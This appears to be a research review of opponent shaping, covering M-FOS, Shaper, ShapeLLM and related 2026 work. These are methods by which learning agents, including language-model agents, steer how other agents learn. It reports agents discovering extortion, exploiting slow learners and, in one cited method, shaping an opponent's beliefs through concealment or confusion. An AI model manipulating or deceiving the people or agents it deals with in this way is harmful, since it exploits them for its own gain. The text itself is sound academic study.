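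Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used data from a real search-advertising market to test whether inferred values help predict later bids. When conditions stayed the same, regret-based methods predicted about as well as the best machine-learning methods for time series. When conditions changed between the training and test periods, they did much better, as one would hope of methods that infer what bidders want instead of extrapolating from their past bids. They also beat methods that assume bidders always respond optimally to the competition. Predictions improved further when the model allowed bidders to care about visibility as well as profit, a motive that could also explain some of the overbidding in the laboratory.

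## Shaping without a model of the goal, from M-FOS to language-model agents

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) introduces M-FOS, which, unlike LOLA and its successors, needs neither the opponent's rewards nor a model of how the opponent learns. Agent 1 plays a series of games against an opponent that learns between games, and is rewarded for its total return over the series. Over many such series, it learns by trial and error how to behave so that the opponent's learning benefits agent 1. Similarly, a search engine could raise its revenue without knowing what a click is worth to any advertiser, by trying different auction rules for months at a time and keeping the ones under which bidders learned to pay more.

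### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game, which Lu and colleagues call the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the original game.

- The state is the pair of policies that the agents used in the previous episode, (θ¹ₜ₋₁, θ²ₜ₋₁).
- The action is agent 1's choice of policy for the next episode, θ¹ₜ.
- The reward is agent 1's return in that episode, V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ).

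An outer policy, which is a neural network with its own parameters, chooses θ¹ₜ after each episode, while agent 2 updates θ² by whatever rule it uses. The outer policy's parameters change only between series, in the direction that increases

J = Σₜ V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

In the matrix games, the sum covers 100 episodes. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, but M-FOS can accept lower reward in the first ten episodes if it gains more in the other ninety. Because J contains no derivative of agent 2's update, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

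Agent 2's reward function affects J only through changes in agent 2's policy. The four versions of agent 2 in the background section learn identically, although agent 1's choices help some of them and harm another. M-FOS would face the same states, actions and rewards against each version, so it would learn the same outer policy and could not distinguish helping agent 2 from harming it.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

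Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues. The table shows average returns per round.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS earns far more reward against a naive learner than LOLA does, although LOLA has a perfect model of how that learner updates. M-FOS's win over LOLA itself is less certain because it depends on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, and they report the better result. Against LOLA, that result came from the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA averaged −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

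The strategy that M-FOS discovered resembles extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate player chooses its cooperation probabilities so that, over a long run, its gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. With a multiple of 3,

agent 1's average + 2 = 3 × (agent 2's average + 2)

One policy that enforces this cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after cooperating alone, 0.5 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. Agent 2 can then choose the agents' total gain but not how they divide it.

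| Agent 2's behaviour | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Cooperates half the time | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always cooperates | −0.71 | −1.57 |

Agent 2 does best by always cooperating, even though agent 1 takes three quarters of the gain. A naive learner, which only tries to raise its own return, will therefore learn to cooperate with its extortioner. To resist, it would have to accept lower returns for a while in the hope of changing agent 1's behaviour, which it never does.

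To test for extortion, Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best response to it. M-FOS averaged a return of −0.71, and the two players' returns lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as expected under extortion.

M-FOS left the naive learner even worse off, with an average payoff of −2.14. No extortion strategy can push its victim below −2, because the victim can always defect. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between plain defection and something like extortion. The learner adjusts by one gradient step at a time, so it keeps cooperating for a while after cooperation has stopped benefiting it. M-FOS exploits this slowness as well as the learner's payoffs.

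Writing down an extortion strategy requires knowing both players' payoffs, since both appear in the formula. M-FOS finds one without access to agent 2's payoffs by training against opponents with those payoffs.

### Other games and self-play

In repeated matching pennies, M-FOS won an average of 0.20 per round from a naive learner, while LOLA won 0.02. LOLA settles near the equilibrium, which protects it from exploitation, whereas M-FOS keeps leading the learner to play predictably and countering its next move.

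In the game of chicken, with a penalty of 100 for a crash, M-FOS scored 0.97 out of a possible 1 against a naive learner. It scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because LOLA drives straight ahead from its first update onward and M-FOS had to start with a random policy. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged about −86, so they crashed most of the time.

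Two M-FOS agents can also train against each other, but the result depends heavily on their initialization. Lu and colleagues therefore first train each agent against naive learners, then gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents largely learned tit-for-tat.

The Coin Game is too complex for the outer policy to read and write whole networks, so it reads the moves from the last episode and passes a vector to the network that plays the next one. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.56, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each.

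### Access to the opponent replaces knowledge of its goal

In the matrix games, M-FOS has access to agent 2's policy parameters, as LOLA does. M-FOS also makes the more demanding assumption that agent 1 can practise on opponents like the one it will meet. Each training batch in these games contains 4,096 series of 100 episodes, or about 410,000 opponent updates, and the opponent restarts from a new random policy after every series. A company could train this way against a copy of its rival's software, but it could not reset the rival itself.

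Someone must also give the practice opponents a reward function so that they can learn. M-FOS never reads that function, but the training environment contains it. If the real opponent has a different goal, the outer policy might be well prepared for the practice opponents but not for the real one.

In principle, agent 1 could practise on opponents with many different goals and learn to tell them apart by how they change. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) describe the memory this would require in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They distinguish history, the events of the current episode, from context, which covers earlier episodes in the series and so contains evidence of how the opponent learns. Their method, Shaper, simplifies M-FOS to a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes. They suggest that context could let a shaping agent adapt to a change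 in its opponent's learning rate or "implicitly infer their objective function".

Khan and colleagues trained Shaper against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, then tested it against a learner that stopped updating after two episodes, which it had not encountered in training. Shaper exploited opponents that had stopped while cooperative and defected against those that had stopped while defecting. Its average payoff was −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. The network must therefore have detected something about whether its opponent was still learning. All the opponents had the same payoffs, though, so Shaper did not need to infer a goal.

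Khan and colleagues also paired shaping agents with each other after training them only against naive learners. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, Shaper scored 22.4 against a naive learner, 7.3 against M-FOS, and 28.6 against Good Shepherd, a third shaping method. Shaping agents can evidently score higher or lower against unfamiliar opponents than against the naive learners they trained with.

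Shaper did not need much insight into its opponent to succeed in the grid game either. Early in each series, it picked up most of the coins, especially the "defect" ones, so its opponent was left mostly with "cooperate" coins and learned that collecting them brought some reward. The opponent scored 21.5, about four times what two naive learners get when they train together.

The Coin Game results need even more caution. A trained agent can reach most coins before a beginner does, which keeps the beginner from learning anything. The positions of the players and coins also often reveal who has just defected, so an agent without memory can retaliate. Good Shepherd, which has no memory of earlier moves, did about as well as Shaper in this game.

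*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. A single Shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total payoff, but the benefit shrank as the number of players grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Beyond that share, shapers exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell.

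### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these methods to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each copy reads a description of a two-action game and answers with a single letter, such as C for cooperate. One copy, the opponent, is a naive learner that updates with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updates only after a series of five episodes, to increase its total reward over the series.

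Shaper's memory is the internal state of a recurrent network, which language models of this type lack. ShapeLLM therefore puts the memory into the prompt. The shaper and the naive learner it plays against both see what each player did in the last round. Only the shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred so far in the series, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts don't reset when the opponent updates, so they carry some information about its learning. They also keep the prompt short, but they leave out the order of events. A shaper that reads "CC: 20, DD: 20" can't tell whether its opponent is becoming more cooperative or less.

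The table shows average rewards per round after training. In the cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
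| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, players each get a reward of 4 if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hares always gives some reward. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, but when a shaper was present, every pair hunted the stag.

The highest reward in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is 4, so the shaper defected almost all the time against an opponent that almost always cooperated. This goes beyond extortion. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by defecting, and an opponent in matching pennies could have averaged 0 by choosing at random. These opponents were therefore far from a best response at the end of training, and it is unclear how long they would have stayed there if they had kept learning.

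The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes within each episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed learner usually won, but it always lost when its opponent used different letters for its actions. The letters matter because they change how the untrained model tends to play.

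Garcia Segura and colleagues used this effect to create three opponents, choosing letters so that the models initially took the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Shapers scored between 3.95 and 3.99 against all three in the prisoner's dilemma. However, they trained a new shaper for each opponent, so the results show that the training procedure works for various starting points, but not that a trained shaper can handle an opponent it has never met. In the main experiments too, they evaluated each shaper with the opponent it had trained alongside.

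Unlike M-FOS, the shaper has access to its opponent's goal, because the prompt lists both players' payoffs for every outcome. The entry "C/D: 0/4", for instance, means that a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and the other gets 4. The shaper might use its opponent's payoffs to predict how the opponent will learn, or it might ignore them and rely on trial and error. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not remove or change those payoffs to find out which it does. They acknowledge that they tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation.

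### Inferring the opponent within a single game

M-FOS and ShapeLLM both need a fast learner and a slow one. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this division by using sequence models as agents. These are networks that read the whole game so far and choose the next move. A sequence model can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The same agent can therefore learn quickly within a game and slowly across games.

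The agents play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies. Like the policies in LOLA's prisoner's dilemma, a fixed strategy consists of five cooperation probabilities, here all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents are not told which kind of opponent they face.

An agent facing this mixture benefits from adapting to its opponent. As in the earlier calculation for tit-for-tat, cooperating is better than defecting only if the opponent reciprocates strongly enough. Among random opponents that respond only to the agent's last move, about one in eight reciprocates that strongly. An agent that treated them all alike would do best by always defecting, but one that identifies the strong reciprocators can do better by cooperating with them.

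Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One is a standard actor-critic method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a sequence model to predict the next action, observation and reward in a game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead and then chooses action a with probability proportional to

p(a | history) · exp(β · Q(history, a))

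Here p is the model's prediction of the agent's own action, Q is the return in the simulated rounds, and β is a small constant. The model then trains on the resulting games, so it learns to predict the improved behaviour. With both methods, the agents came to cooperate.

### How mutual extortion leads to cooperation

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion, following an explanation by Meulemans and colleagues. To test this, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which adapted by cooperating more than its share.

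Finally, they let two extortionate agents train against each other. Two copies of the fixed extortion strategy described earlier would get stuck defecting, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. But each would gain by cooperating more, because every act of cooperation raises the pair's total payoff by 1, and a player facing the extortion strategy receives a quarter of that total. In the experiment, the agents pushed each other towards cooperation within games, and training then reinforced the change.

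This last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method. Agents trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

In two further experiments, Weis and colleagues removed one ingredient each and the agents ended up defecting against each other:

- **No fixed strategies.** The agents played only against another learning agent. They had no need to adapt to different opponents, so they never became vulnerable to extortion. For Predictive Policy Improvement, Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so this comparison changed two things at once.
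- **Opponents with labels.** At the start of each game, the agent received a fixed opponent's five probabilities, or a sign that it faced another learner. It could then look up the right response instead of inferring it from play.

In the second result, giving the agents more information made them worse off. An agent that recognises other learners by a label can defect against them without adapting during the game, so the other side has no adaptation to exploit. Inference helps here because it makes an agent open to influence.

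However, the agents infer policies rather than goals. The fixed strategies have no rewards, so the five probabilities describe such an opponent completely. The learning agents do have a goal, but it is the same for all of them, so no agent has to infer another's.

### A test for a represented goal

None of these experiments shows that an agent represents its opponent's goal. Each shaper trained with opponents that all had the same reward function, so it could do well by learning how such opponents react, without inferring their goal.

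A better test would keep the opponent's past behaviour the same and change its payoffs. Suppose agent 2 chooses between left and right, and has chosen left 20 times in a row. This could be because it cares only about its own payoff, cares equally about both agents' payoffs, or has a habit of going left. The table lists agent 2's payoff first, then agent 1's.

| Game | Left pays | Right pays | Selfish | Cares about both | Habit |
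|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 rounds | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | Left | Left | Left |
| Change A | 2, 3 | 3, 0 | Right | Left | Left |
| Change B | 3, 0 | 2, 3 | Left | Right | Left |

An experimenter would announce one of the changes and ask agent 1 to predict agent 2's next move. If agent 1 has learned only a policy, it will predict left whichever change is announced. If change A leads it to predict right, it is at least using agent 2's payoffs.

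That prediction alone wouldn't show that agent 1 had inferred the goal, because agent 1 might assume that every agent is selfish. The experimenter would also need a second record of play, in which agent 2 gave up some of its own payoff to help agent 1. An agent that infers goals should then make a different prediction for the same change. Similarly, a shaping agent that infers goals should change how it tries to influence agent 2, and should do so before agent 2 takes another learning step.

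M-FOS would fail this test by design, since it receives no information about payoffs and could react only after agent 2 began to learn differently. ShapeLLM would be easy to test by editing only the opponent's payoffs in the prompt and leaving the counts and last moves unchanged. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained would first need practice in games with different payoffs.

### What language models represent about an opponent

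Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, come closest to a test of this kind. They studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they played repeated two-action games. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict a fact about the opponent from the model's internal activity just before the model chose an action.

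The prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the probe had to tell which one the model was facing. When the types differed in how often they took each action, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type had separate strategies for "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest condition, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium play for each set of payoffs and compare it with the observed actions. Accuracy was no better than in the second condition, and sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking the models directly also gave no evidence that they could solve the problem.

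The larger models nevertheless chose the best response most often in the hardest condition. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the opponent's past moves and the stated payoffs, without inferring its type. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred a goal. The probes could have missed a nonlinear representation, but there is little sign that these models identified even which of two listed payoff tables their opponent had.

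Sobotka and colleagues found better evidence that the models represent an opponent's policy and use it. They shifted the models' internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of games, the model's play moved closer to how it would play against that strategy, a real but weak effect given that 50% was expected by chance. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the strategy the probe had read out.

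Other recent work on language-model agents also focuses on strategies. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), an agent rewrites the history of a repeated game from its opponent's point of view and prompts a language model to choose which strategy from a fixed list fits that history. The agent then simulates the game against that strategy to decide what to do. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can reconstruct the program controlling another player from that player's behaviour. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), agents adapt during repeated negotiations by simulating the other side, without further training.

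*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shapes the opponent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters. It assumes that the opponent updates its beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule, and it calculates how agent 1's actions will change them. Depending on its rewards, agent 1 may then cooperate, conceal something or cause confusion. The method improved play in simple games with mixed motives but was less reliable in games with hidden roles. It assumes how beliefs change, much as LOLA assumes how policies change, and it doesn't need to infer the opponent's preferences from how the opponent learns.

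Researchers can already measure a language model's preferences from outside by varying payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) puts models into 500 random scenarios per game, with different returns, stakes and degrees of inequality, so that different preferences favour different actions. It also tells the model exactly how its partner will behave, so a selfish choice can't result from a wrong guess about the partner. But an agent in the middle of a game usually can't change its opponent's payoffs at will or control what its opponent believes. A brief search found no experiment in which one language-model agent infers another's preferences from how it learns and then uses them to shape that other agent.
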